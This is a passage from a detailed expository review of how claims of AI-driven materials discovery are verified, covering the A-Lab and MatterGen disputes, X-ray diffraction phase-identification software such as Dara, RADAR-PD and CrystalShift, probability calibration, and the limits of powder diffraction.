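A peak's strength depends on the square of this sum, so the ratio is (16/96)², or about 2.8 per cent. The geometry of a powder measurement favours peaks at low angles, here by a factor of about 4.6. The 100 peak should therefore be roughly 13 per cent as strong as the 200 peak. A peak that strong is easy to see in a clean pattern, so its absence is good evidence against the predicted ordering. Leeman and colleagues also found that the structure file the A-Lab team supplied for this sample already had magnesium and nickel mixed on the same sites, so the team's own fit did not use the predicted structure.

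The size of the unit cell gives a second piece of evidence. Vegard's law says that the cell edge of a solid solution, a crystal in which two metals share sites in variable proportions, changes in step with its composition. For magnesium oxide (4.214 ångströms), nickel oxide (4.1718) and the product (4.20311), it gives a magnesium fraction of

(4.20311 − 4.1718) / (4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.03131 / 0.0422 ≈ 0.74

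That is very close to the three-quarters in the formula Mg₃NiO₄. Leeman and colleagues take this match as support for a disordered solid solution with the same composition as the starting mixture.

The method is probably less accurate than this agreement suggests. The critics also cite a published cell edge of 4.1889 ångströms for MgNiO₂, in which half the metal atoms are magnesium. The same calculation gives 41 per cent for that compound instead of 50. So the cell edge suggests only that the two oxides combined in about the right proportions.

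Slight ordering could still have gone unnoticed, because the strength of the 100 peak depends on the square of the degree of order. At 30 per cent of full order, the 100 peak would be only about 1 per cent as strong as the 200 peak, so noise might hide it.

In their revised supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trace the disordered material to a 1992 study that made most of the magnesium–nickel oxide series, including a composition with a quarter nickel. The supplement also lists the reactions that the A-Lab learned during its own experiments, including one in which magnesium oxide and nickel oxide combine to form MgNiO₂ between 800 and 900 °C. The recipe for Mg₃NiO₄ used the same two powders, heated to 1,000 °C. The laboratory's own records therefore contained evidence for the most likely alternative.

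### The A-Lab's replies and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he supplied further data to support the original claims and conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He wrote that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair answer to complaints about rough fits, since a rough fit can still identify the right phase and guide a search, but it doesn't address the complaint that many of the identifications were wrong.

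Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally in a 2026 *Author Correction*. They report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand, upheld 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes, and found the other four inconclusive from XRD alone. They also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which they had included in the training data by mistake. They write that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Reviewers assessed the re-analysis after publication.

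The correction's 36 successes differ from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. The critics' set contains Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and two materials that the A-Lab team made only with manual intervention, Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂. The correction's set excludes all three and includes at least three of the partial successes, which the critics counted separately. Subtracting the errors in one set from the successes in the other would therefore give a meaningless number.

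The new analysis comes closer to what the critics had asked for. In the corrected article, Szymanski and colleagues describe checking whether any known phase other than the target could account for the peaks and, if so, comparing its fit with the target's. They report that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target. But they count a disordered version of a target as the target if it has the same crystal structure and overall composition. Leeman and colleagues treat the known disordered crystal as the main rival to the target, while the A-Lab's rule can count the same crystal as a success. The two groups can therefore agree about what is in a sample and still disagree about whether the prediction came true.

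Szymanski and colleagues have a reason for their rule. The usual calculations cannot represent a site that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel, so a database lists an ordered structure even when the real material may be partly disordered. If the ordered entry stands for whichever arrangement forms, a disordered product matches the prediction. But such a match cannot show that the product differs from a disordered material chemists already know.

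The revised supplement shows how often the question arises. For each of the 57 targets, Szymanski and colleagues list any earlier report of the same or a related composition. They found one for 44 targets, and the A-Lab or its scientists made, or may have made, 38 of those. Of the 13 targets with no earlier report, they made or may have made only four. (The "may have" covers the four inconclusive cases.)

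The team had not given the recipe software those earlier reports, so the pattern doesn't mean the A-Lab was copying known recipes for its targets. Perhaps chemists had already made the compounds that are easy to make. Whatever the reason, the corrected success rate of 63 per cent is a poor guide to how the A-Lab would do with compositions nobody has tried.

The four possible successes with no earlier report are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. They are the A-Lab's best candidates for a discovery. Leeman and colleagues wrote that the predicted pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate containing no calcium. They considered the original fits for the other three too poor to count as evidence. Szymanski and colleagues have since refitted their data by hand, so that objection may no longer apply. Measuring the composition of the CaNi(PO₃)₄ sample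 could show whether it contains calcium, which better fitting would not.

Leeman and colleagues thought the sample labelled KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂ was probably a known disordered material. But in the supplement, Szymanski and colleagues cite a 1991 study of nearly the same composition that found the sodium and potassium mostly or completely ordered. The prediction of order may well have been right, although the material was still not new.

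The critics do not appear to have published a reply to the correction, but in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) call its definition of success less strict than their own. They counted a prediction as successful only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They melted together the ingredients of 34 predicted compounds with an electric arc, fitted ordered and disordered models, and looked for the extra peaks that only ordering produces.

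Three of the 34 passed: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Ten others formed either a disordered version of the predicted structure or a structure whose ordering could not be determined from the data. If Di Gianluca and colleagues had accepted disordered versions and ignored earlier reports, as the corrected A-Lab article does, they could have counted as many as 16 successes. The same samples could therefore give a success rate of 9 per cent or as high as 47 per cent, depending on how success is defined.

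They also learned that a database can be an unreliable record of what is known. Only a later, more thorough literature search showed that chemists had already reported three of the compounds they made. One, YSnCu, was in the ICSD, but the Materials Project labelled it theoretical. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) similarly reports that nine of its 16 experiments produced the target or another crystal form of it, but only three of the nine had no known counterpart in the ICSD.

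Some predictions can meet a strict standard. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite earlier work by Gautier and colleagues, who tried to make 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood chemical family. Fifteen formed with the predicted ordering, at compositions nobody had reported.

### The dispute over MatterGen

A similar argument followed the release of MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. Its developers used it to predict TaCr₂O₆, a hard oxide of tantalum and chromium, and reported making a disordered version. Juelsholt argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026) that the material they made belongs to a family known since 1971.

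The predicted crystal consists of three stacked unit cells of rutile, a common oxide structure, with tantalum and chromium on separate sites. In the sample, the two metals shared their sites, which left an ordinary rutile cell. Chemists had already reported that structure with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. The published oxygen coordinates look different, but they agree within the measurement error once one crystal is rotated by 90 degrees. Juelsholt found the older compound in the reference collection that MatterGen's developers had used to check for novelty.

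The composition of the sample is also in doubt. The developers reported one tantalum atom for every two of chromium. Juelsholt refitted their diffraction data and obtained 43 per cent tantalum and 57 per cent chromium, which is closer to the known compound. Juelsholt attributes the difference to how the first fit treated the vibration of the atoms, which weakens the diffraction peaks. The developers' fit had no vibration, which is physically impossible, and the proportions of the metals shifted to compensate. Juelsholt's fit matches the data more closely, but it relies on a correction for an instrument whose details the developers did not publish, and Juelsholt concedes that the new composition may also be wrong.

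Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen predicted, but that is a very low bar for novelty, because a solid solution has endless unreported compositions. Juelsholt suggests that one of them could still matter if it belonged to a combination of elements or a range of compositions that nobody had explored, or if it had better properties than its neighbours. But chemists had already explored the tantalum–chromium rutiles, and the developers measured a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound. On this evidence the material was not an important discovery. Juelsholt's claim in the subtitle that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset" is a little too strong, because the predicted composition differs from that of the known compound.

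The developers knew about the general problem. *MatterGen* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, gives the example of NaNiIO₆, a known material that the novelty filter passed as new. It explains that a structure can look new before a calculation moves its atoms into their best positions, and match a known structure afterwards. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review, adds that MatterGen's workflow already tried to match ordered structures with their disordered counterparts. According to the review, the remaining difficulty is recognising when an ordered prediction only approximates a known disordered material.

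### Who should interpret the result

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) conclude from such difficulties that AI systems should work as co-scientists, with people keeping at least one part of the job, such as choosing the problem or interpreting the results. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, they write that physical verification is "slow, partial, and itself requires interpretation".

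The main example is the search for solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions through a solid-state battery. To measure how well a material conducts ions, researchers record an impedance spectrum, which shows how a sample responds to alternating current at different frequencies. The spectrum combines the effects of the crystal itself, the boundaries between its grains and the contacts with the electrodes. A disappointing result could come from any of the three, and a researcher who blames the crystal without checking the others may abandon a good material.

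Bisht and colleagues also think that current agents are bad at looking for evidence against their own hypotheses. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues' study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the runs, and refutation led them to revise a belief in only 26 per cent of cases. An agent with these habits would be prone to positive testing even if its instruments and fitting software were excellent.

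These findings support making comparison with known materials compulsory, but they give less support to leaving that comparison to people, who contributed to several of the mistakes described above. The A-Lab's scientists took over when an automated fit was poor, and they replaced predicted structures with disordered ones during this manual work. Peer reviewers approved the MatterGen paper even though it modeled atoms as not vibrating. A simple program that always fitted both the ordered and the disordered structure could have flagged Mg₃NiO₄ on the first day.

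Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased and often wrong, but they argue that an AI system should be compared with science as a whole, which has peer review, replication and rivals with a reason to look for mistakes. The A-Lab dispute supports their argument, since outsiders found the problems within days using only what the team had published.

Preferring known explanations can also lead scientists to reject a real discovery. In 1982 Dan Shechtman recorded a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out for any crystal that repeats regularly. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, until they accepted that a crystal could be ordered without repeating. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the literature of the time would have rejected the result. But the test Leeman and colleagues propose would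 have helped Shechtman, because it requires sceptics to produce a known material that fits the data. His critics wrongly assumed that such an explanation had to exist.

One remedy that Bisht and colleagues propose is for AI systems to register each hypothesis in a public repository before any simulation or laboratory test begins. This would have exposed the second of the four A-Lab errors, changing the structure to match the pattern. A registered prediction for Mg₃NiO₄ could have specified separate sites for magnesium and nickel, and a peak at 21.1 degrees.

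## The case for reporting several possible answers

Several structures can fit a diffraction pattern about equally well. If software reports only the best fit, people who use the result don't learn about the others. On a third view of confirmation, the software should report every interpretation the data allow and grade each one, and the choice among them should wait for a further measurement or an expert's judgment. The A-Lab's critics also wanted chemists to test known alternatives, but mainly to settle whether anyone could claim a new material. On the third view, the alternatives stay on the record until other evidence rules them out.

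The strongest reason for keeping several possible readings of each sample is that an autonomous laboratory acts on each reading immediately. When the A-Lab was trying to make CaFe₂P₂O₉, its program looked for recipes that would avoid two phosphates it had identified in earlier samples. If it had misidentified them, it would have avoided the wrong substances and recorded the mistake in its data on which powders react. Such errors accumulate. If software reads each sample correctly 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, five readings will all be right only about 33 per cent of the time. A laboratory that has kept the second-best reading of each sample can return to it when a later result makes no sense.

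Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Dara*, warn that wrong interpretations may harm an algorithm's decisions more than a human expert's. Their program, also called Dara, looks for all the combinations of known phases that explain a powder pattern. The A-Lab's Gerbrand Ceder is a co-author, and his laboratory now uses the program.

### How Dara searches

Dara takes the structures that contain the sample's elements from a database such as the Crystallography Open Database, then removes molecular crystals, organic crystals and duplicates. It also drops any phase that is too unstable, meaning that its calculated energy is more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable alternative. Phases with no calculated energy stay on the list. For the patterns that the Berkeley group and its collaborators submitted, the median list had 281 phases, which could form about 14 billion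 sets of five.

To avoid refining billions of combinations of phases, Dara builds a search tree. The tree begins with no phases, and each branch adds one. Dara adds phases in descending order of the intensity of their strongest peak, so the search reaches each combination only once.

Before adding a phase, Dara compares its calculated peaks with the measured ones. A peak can match, match in position but differ in height by more than a factor of five, appear only in the measurement ("missing" from the calculation), or appear only in the calculation ("extra"). Dara adds up the intensities in each category:

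Score = (matched + wrong height − 0.1 × missing − 0.5 × extra) / total measured

Suppose the measured peaks have a total intensity of 100. A candidate phase matches 60 of it, leaves 40 unexplained and predicts extra peaks with an intensity of 10. Its score is (60 − 4 − 5)/100, or 0.51. Dara subtracts only a tenth of the unexplained intensity because another phase may account for it. It subtracts half of the extra intensity because a phase that is really present should normally show all its strong peaks. Dara then keeps the candidates above the point where the scores fall most sharply.

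Dara runs Rietveld refinement on each surviving combination, allowing the cell edges to change by at most 1 per cent. Many of the added phases have nearly identical patterns, so Dara groups those with a similarity of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. It continues the search with one representative of each group, favouring a phase that fits well with little change to its cell, but lists the other members in the final report. A branch ends when another phase would improve the fit by less than 2 per cent, or when the combination has five phases. Dara measures this improvement with a residual that, unlike Rwp, leaves out the fitted background.

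Dara sorts the finished combinations into clusters of similar fit quality and reports everything in the best cluster. That may be one answer that fits much better than the rest, or several that fit about equally well.

One sample contained lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen. Dara returned four answers, with Rwp between 2.20 and 2.33 per cent. All four included a sodium aluminium silicate and a lithium oxide containing some mixture of cobalt and aluminium. The third phase was silicon dioxide in one answer, and in the others a cobalt oxide or silicate, an aluminium cobalt oxide, or a sodium cobalt oxide. Each could explain a peak near 36.5 degrees, but too many of the third phase's other peaks overlapped with those of the two main phases to show which candidate was correct. A program that reported only the answer with the lowest Rwp would have picked one of these candidates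 based on a difference of at most 0.13 percentage points.

### How well Dara works

Fei and colleagues first mixed commercial powders in known proportions and compared Dara with Jade, a widely used commercial program. They then heated pairs of powders in the A-Lab and had a human expert analyse the products as well.

| Test | Dara | Jade | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mixtures, 2-minute scans: all phases found, none added | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | not tested |
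| Known mixtures, 8-minute scans: all phases found, none added | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | not tested |
| Reaction products: every peak explained | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The known mixtures are the better test of accuracy, although even their composition was not always certain. In one mixture, both programs found about 3 per cent of a bismuth compound that nobody had added. It may have formed during mixing, and Fei and colleagues left it out of the scoring.

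The close agreement between Dara and the expert on the reaction products is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knew the true answer in advance, an explained peak can still have the wrong explanation, and the expert had seen Dara's suggestions. The main reason to report several answers is that the right one may be lower on the list, but this test counted only Dara's top answer, so it did not measure how often that happened.

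One of Dara's failures came from its peak matching. A product of iron oxide and yttrium oxide had a clear peak near 20 degrees that belonged to the ordinary form of yttrium oxide. The main phase, YFeO₃, has a small peak at about the same angle, so Dara attributed the measured peak to that phase and chose the wrong form of yttrium oxide.

### A faster method and its answer key

The right phase can also drop out because its database entry has slightly different cell edges from the crystal in the sample. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (Yadav, Cheng and Doucet, 2026) gives the example of copper in a sample of LK-99, a lead-based material. The database listed copper's cell edge as 3.577 ångströms, but in the sample it was about 3.616. This 1 per cent difference could make the refinement reduce its estimate of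 copper to almost nothing, although copper made up about a quarter of the sample.

Their program, RADAR-PD, first reduces each pattern to 64 broad bins, so that small shifts in the peaks matter less. A neural network compares the bins with those of each candidate and usually shortlists 10 to 20. The program then stretches or compresses each candidate's unit cell by up to 3 per cent to find the best alignment, and checks the result by refinement. It can show a user the five leading candidates within a minute. For the final analysis, however, it keeps only the candidate with the largest refined share before it looks for the next phase, so it narrows to one candidate earlier than Dara does.

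Yadav and colleagues tested both programs on 291 of the RRUFF mineral patterns. RADAR-PD found the reference phase in 232 (79.7 per cent) and Dara in 187 (64.3 per cent). RADAR-PD took an average of 19.0 minutes per sample, and Dara took 84.8. The difference in accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but it depends on an answer key that a language model helped to write.

RRUFF does not link its powder patterns to particular database structures, so Yadav and colleagues looked for structures with the same elements as each mineral and cell dimensions within 5 per cent of the mineral's. They gave GPT-4 the candidates for each mineral and asked it to choose the best-supported one, which produced 1,430 labels. Refinement and a visual check reduced these to 291. They then used a second GPT-4 prompt to judge whether any phase a program proposed was equivalent to the reference.

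The refinement gave the reference labels some protection against GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4's judging had no such automatic check, though Yadav and colleagues saved its reasoning so that people could audit it. The prompt also told GPT-4 to tolerate defects and lower-symmetry variants if they corresponded to the same powder phase. That is sensible for naming a mineral, but an ordered crystal is often a lower-symmetry variant of a disordered one. A program could therefore confuse the two, the kind of error at the centre of the A-Lab dispute, and still be marked correct.

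A lenient judge would probably raise both programs' scores, so RADAR-PD's lead may be more reliable than either percentage. Other choices could have affected the lead. The 5 per cent tolerance admitted minerals whose cells differed from the database by more than Dara's usual limit of 1 per cent. Any correct phase on a program's list earned full credit, and wrong ones carried no penalty, so a longer list could raise a score but not lower it. A fair test of programs that return lists would also report how long the lists were.

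### Attaching probabilities

Dara ranks its answers by fit, but the ranking doesn't show how much more likely one is than another. *Probabilistic Phase Labeling and Lattice Refinement for Autonomous Material Research* (Chang, Ament and colleagues, 2023) presents CrystalShift, which gives each combination of phases a probability. The user supplies the candidate structures, and the program searches a tree of combinations, extending only those that fit best.

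For each combination, CrystalShift estimates how probable the measured pattern would be if those phases were present. It averages over the possible cell edges, peak widths and amounts instead of using only the values that fit best. This counts against a combination that fits only when many adjustable quantities take very particular values. The program then divides each result by the total:

P(combination) = evidence for that combination / total evidence for all combinations considered

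Here "evidence" means the averaged probability of the pattern. The calculation normally gives every combination the same probability before the measurement, but a laboratory with good reason to think some are more likely could use a different prior.

A probability is useful for planning only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the labels the software gives a probability of 80 per cent are right. To check this, researchers run the software on patterns with known answers, sort its predictions into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose 600 predictions have 90 per cent confidence but 80 per cent are right, and another 400 have 60 per cent confidence and 60 per cent are right. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4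 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

Software can often correct overconfidence with a single number. CrystalShift multiplies the logarithm of each combination's evidence by a constant, a method called temperature scaling. A constant of 0.5, for example, reduces odds of 100 to 1 to 10 to 1, which lowers the probability from 99 to 91 per cent.

Chang and colleagues made three sets of 10,000 synthetic patterns, with noise equal to 3, 5 and 7 per cent of the strongest peak. They chose the constant using the 5 per cent set and applied it to the other two. CrystalShift's probabilities stayed close to the observed success rates, and its calibration error was 3 to 50 times lower than those of two neural networks. Temperature scaling did not suit the networks, so the team gave them a simpler correction. The comparison mainly shows that a change in noise affects CrystalShift's calibration less than the networks',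 and real patterns can differ from synthetic ones in many other ways.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A laboratory with several graded answers still has to decide what to write in its report. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes that the evidence should license a claim, meaning that it should be strong enough to justify making that kind of claim. The strength of the evidence depends on factors such as how directly the test bears on the claim, how independent the test was of the system that made the prediction, and whether anyone has reproduced the result. Evidence may license a claim that turns out to be false, or not yet be strong enough to license one that is true.

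Li sets out a ladder of seven levels. At the lowest, an AI system has proposed a hypothesis. The next three require support from computation, a controlled experiment, and an independent replication, respectively. Above them come claims about causes, then general regularities, then readiness for practical use. If a claim goes beyond its evidence, Li calls the shortfall an "epistemic debt". The laboratory can then gather more evidence or make a weaker claim.

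To weaken the claim properly, the laboratory considers less ambitious versions and reports the strongest one the evidence supports. There may be more than one such version. For example, the evidence might support a precise statement about one sample and a looser statement about the whole batch, neither of which implies the other. Li also wants each report to name a stronger claim that the evidence does not support.

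For Dara's sample with four answers, the evidence might support saying that it contains the two main phases and probably a third that diffraction cannot identify. Saying that it contains aluminium cobalt oxide would go too far. Li uses the A-Lab as an example. In Li's account, it demonstrated an automated way to make and characterise target compounds, but claims that it discovered new materials would depend on corrected phase identification, checks for novelty and independent review.

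Li leaves each field to decide how much evidence a claim requires, so the scheme would not settle the A-Lab dispute over disordered products. It would, however, make each side write down the evidence it requires before counting successes.

### Acting on an uncertain answer

Keeping many hypotheses could halt a closed loop. Eight candidate phases can form 92 combinations of up to three, and 30 candidates can form 4,525. Dara can take hours when the database holds many structures for the elements in a sample, and Dara's slowest analysis in the comparison with RADAR-PD took almost 19 hours. An expert who receives dozens of nearly equivalent answers may also just choose the first.

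Faster computation removes part of this problem. *Bayesian inference to identify crystalline structures for XRD* (2023) warned that tens or hundreds of candidates produce a very large number of combinations. *Rapid, Comprehensive Search of Crystalline Phases from X-ray Diffraction in Seconds* (2025) reported searching 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion, in 7.2 seconds, using graphics processors and an approximation that avoids calculating each combination separately.

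A loop can also choose its next experiment without first settling on one answer. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Chang, Amsler and colleagues, 2026) describes SARA-H, a system that does this. It uses a laser to heat narrow stripes of a thin oxide film. Each stripe is hottest in the middle, so it samples a range of temperatures. An X-ray beam produces 151 patterns across the stripe, and software picks out a few representative ones. CrystalShift supplies the five most likely interpretations for each of three patterns, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 interpretations of the stripe.

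The planning program receives the average amount of each phase, weighted by probability. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a sample is 80 per cent target and a 40 per cent chance that it contains no target, the average is 48 per cent. That average can help the program decide where to look next, but it would be misleading as a published result, because the amount is 80 per cent under one interpretation and zero under the other.

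SARA-H mapped the conditions under which bismuth oxide forms two phases whose patterns differ only in the splitting of some peaks. It reached the team's accuracy threshold after about 50 stripes, whereas an earlier version that used optical measurements needed more than 70. Chang and colleagues attribute the gain to the richer information in the X-ray data and to an easier search objective. They did not compare SARA-H with a version that passed on only the most likely label, so the experiment shows that a loop can run on uncertain answers but not that this makes it learn faster.

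Experts also kept the number of candidate phases manageable. In a campaign on oxides of bismuth and titanium, SARA-H began with 12 candidates. After 45 rounds, experts removed some that seemed impossible to make by this method, and after another 25 rounds they narrowed the search to three. In melted and rapidly cooled films whose grains lay in similar directions, many of the expected peaks disappeared and the automatic labels became unreliable, so experts had to step in there too.

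### When the right answer is missing

Neither speed nor averaging helps if the list lacks the true answer. CrystalShift's probabilities always add up to 100 per cent. If the evidence for three candidates is in the ratio 8 to 1 to 1, the first gets 80 per cent. If all three explained the pattern a thousand times worse, the first would still get 80 per cent, because the ratio would be the same.

The calibration tests could not detect this problem, because every synthetic pattern came from phases on the list. Suppose one real sample in ten contains an unlisted phase, and the software is as confident about those samples as about the others. Labels given 90 per cent confidence would then be right only 81 per cent of the time. A long list of possible answers with a probability beside each could make readers less likely to suspect the error.

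The true phase can be absent for several reasons. Dara's stability filter relies on calculated energies, so a large enough error in one, like the A-Lab's probable error for LaMnO₃, would make the filter remove a real phase before the search began. The phase may also be missing from the database. Fei and colleagues report that Dara fails to identify a family of disordered lithium manganese titanium oxides because the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database has no reference structure for them.

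A good fit to the wrong phase gives no warning of the error, unlike a poor fit or a search that finds nothing. Dara sometimes proposes metallic lithium or sodium, whose few strong peaks are easy to match, although either metal would normally react with the air around the sample. Fei and colleagues suggest using reaction calculations or a language model to remove such answers, but a filter based on what chemists expect could also remove a correct but surprising answer.

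Another remedy is to show the evidence against each candidate. *XMatcher* (Cao, 2026) describes an open-source program that presents every candidate as "an inspectable hypothesis". For each one, it lists the peaks that agree, the expected peaks that are absent, and the measured peaks left unexplained. Unexplained peaks may mean that the sample has an impurity or that the library lacks the right structure. If a user requires certain phases and no combination satisfies that requirement, the program returns no result instead of quietly relaxing it.

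This works only if the missing phase leaves a visible trace. XMatcher's standard library comes from the Materials Project, so XMatcher could not suggest the disordered structure for the Mg₃NiO₄ sample. With the ordered structure made less likely by the absent 100 peak, pure magnesium oxide might look like a good answer, because its main peak is only about a tenth of a degree away. Only a user who had already thought of the disordered structure could upload it for comparison.

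Chang and colleagues suggest that a laboratory looking for new materials could seek out patterns that its software cannot classify. Patterns missing from the library might then lead to new materials, though the search would miss any new material whose pattern closely resembled that of a known one.

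## Can a diffraction pattern identify a material?

Two different structures can produce the same diffraction pattern, so a larger library or a better search can't always tell them apart. Some information about the arrangement of the atoms never reaches the detector in a usable form, and using a powder instead of a single crystal loses more.

### Why different structures can match

Each atom in a crystal scatters a small wave, and for any set of planes these waves add up to a single wave with a height and a timing. Physicists call the timing its phase, which is unrelated to the phases in a sample. The detector records only the wave's intensity, which depends on the square of its height. A computer could calculate where the atoms are from the heights and timings together, but with only the heights, crystallographers usually have to propose a structure and check whether it would produce the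 measured pattern.

The heights do contain the distance and direction between every pair of atoms, but not which atoms each distance connects. Different arrangements with the same set of distances are called homometric and diffract identically. *Homometry in the light of coherent beams* (Ravy, 2013) gives a one-dimensional example, in which a row of sites repeats every eight steps. One crystal has identical atoms at sites 0, 3, 4 and 5, and the other has them at 0, 4, 5 and 7. Because the row repeats, two atoms five steps apart in one direction are three steps apart in the other, so the table gives the shorter distance.

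| First crystal | Distance | Second crystal | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 0 and 4 | 4 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 0 and 5 | 3 |
| 0 and 5 | 3 | 0 and 7 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 4 and 7 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 5 and 7 | 2 |

Both crystals have the same distances between pairs of atoms: 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. But the gaps between neighbouring atoms are 3, 1, 1 and 3 in the first crystal and 4, 1, 2 and 1 in the second, so sliding or reversing one row cannot turn it into the other. Adding up the waves gives the first four peaks relative strengths of 2, 4, 2 and 0 for both crystals.

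Ravy says that exact matches of this kind are rare in real crystals. *Homometric subsets of ℤₙ with cardinality 5* (2024) reports that all such matches between sets of four identical atoms on a repeating row belong to two types. Ravy adds that matches are much more common when disorder is involved. For example, a row of two kinds of atom arranged by the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, a simple rule with no randomness, has the same ordinary diffraction as a row chosen by tossing a coin.

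Baake and Grimm (2012) write in *Mathematical diffraction of aperiodic structures* that a diffraction pattern "rarely determines a structure uniquely". Their standard is mathematical and allows any arrangement of points. A chemist can rule out most of the alternatives as implausible, knowing roughly which elements are present and how close their atoms can get. In the laboratory, the more common problem is that two plausible structures have patterns that differ by less than the experiment can detect.

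### What a powder hides

A single crystal reflects X-rays from each set of planes in a separate direction, so an instrument can measure the reflections one at a time. In a powder, the grains point in every direction, so reflections can be told apart only by their angle, 2θ. Some reflections coincide exactly. In a given cubic crystal, the spacing between planes depends only on h² + k² + l², which is 9 for both the 300 and the 221 planes. Their peaks fall at the same angle whatever the length of the cell edge, and the detector records only their combined intensity. Less symmetrical crystals have fewer exact coincidences but many more peaks, so neighboring peaks overlap.

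Peak intensities matter most for determining whether atoms are ordered. *Antimony arsenide* (2012) examines whether antimony and arsenic take separate sites in SbAs, and notes that only the intensities can show this. The study favors single crystals because they provide the most measured reflections per adjustable parameter. It concludes that the compound is mostly ordered, but recommends confirming this with several kinds of measurement because the ordered and disordered models gave such similar patterns.

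Peak heights are also easy to distort. Flat grains tend to lie flat in the sample holder, so the planes parallel to their faces reflect too strongly. This effect, called preferred orientation, complicates the case of KMn₃O₆, the only layered compound among the A-Lab products that Leeman and colleagues reviewed. In the predicted structure, potassium atoms sit in a regular arrangement between buckled layers. The critics suggest that the A-Lab may instead have made K₀.₃MnO₂, a known compound with neither the regular potassium arrangement nor the buckling. Its main peaks match the measured ones in position but not in height. Preferred orientation could explain the difference, as could an impurity or a second layered phase.

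A phase that makes up a few per cent of a sample produces small peaks, which noise or a larger peak can hide. In *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scanned an alloy twice. After a quick scan in steps of one degree, their software listed an iron–nickel compound alongside the main phase but gave the compound a share of zero. After a scan in steps of 0.02 degrees over a narrower range, it listed a form of iron instead, at about 11 per cent.

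Glass has no repeating planes, so it produces a broad hump rather than sharp peaks. Refinement software usually treats the hump as background, so the proportions from an ordinary refinement cover only the crystalline part of the sample. If a product were 60 per cent glass, 30 per cent target and 10 per cent some other crystal, the refinement would give 75 per cent target. The product would pass the A-Lab's threshold of one half, although less than a third of it is target. A laboratory can detect the glass by mixing in a weighed amount of a crystalline standard. If one part standard goes into four parts of this product, the standard makes up 20 per cent of the mixture, but the refinement would put it at about 38 per cent.

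### The lead–antimony pyrochlores

Five of the A-Lab's claimed successes are pyrochlores, a family of oxides with two kinds of metal site. In all five, lead occupies one kind of site, and antimony shares the other with tin, indium, hafnium, zirconium or iron. The predictions put antimony and its partner on separate sites. Leeman and colleagues found that chemists had reported all five combinations in the 1980s, with the two metals mixed at random.

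X-rays scatter from electrons, so they distinguish ions mainly by how many electrons each has. A neutral indium atom has 49 electrons, tin has 50 and antimony 51. In these compounds they lose three, four and five electrons, which leaves 46 in each ion. Leeman and colleagues calculated the patterns of the ordered and disordered tin compounds and found them almost identical.

They also mistakenly list hafnium among the elements that scatter X-rays much as antimony does. Hafnium has 72 electrons and loses four, which leaves 68.

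| Antimony's partner | Electrons in the ion | Cell edge, ordered structure (Å) | Cell edge, known disordered phase (Å) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | 46 | 10.6168 | 10.5645 | +0.50% |
| Indium | 46 | 10.5845 | 10.5892 | −0.04% |
| Hafnium | 68 | 10.6415 | 10.6126 | +0.27% |
| Zirconium | 36 | 10.6594 | 10.6349 | +0.23% |
| Iron | 23 | 10.4931 | 10.4803 | +0.12% |

Ordering would still be hard to detect in the hafnium compound, because of the lead. The formula Hf₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ contains four lead ions with 80 electrons each. For a peak in which all the metals scatter in step, the total, leaving out oxygen, is

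(4 × 80) + (2 × 68) + (2 × 46) = 548

For a peak that appears only if hafnium and antimony are ordered, the lead cancels and at most

(2 × 68) − (2 × 46) = 44

remains. The ratio of the strengths is (44/548)², or about 0.6 per cent before corrections for angle. The same kind of estimate gave 2.8 per cent for Mg₃NiO₄. A long, careful scan might show whether the hafnium compound is ordered, but an eight-minute scan probably would not. For tin and indium the same sum gives zero, and a longer scan could detect only the slight shifts in atomic positions that ordering might cause.

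The cell edges do not identify the material either. To compare them, Leeman and colleagues converted each ordered structure's cell to an equivalent cube. All five differences in the table are smaller than 0.6 per cent, which is roughly the error that remained in the A-Lab's computed cell edges after correction.

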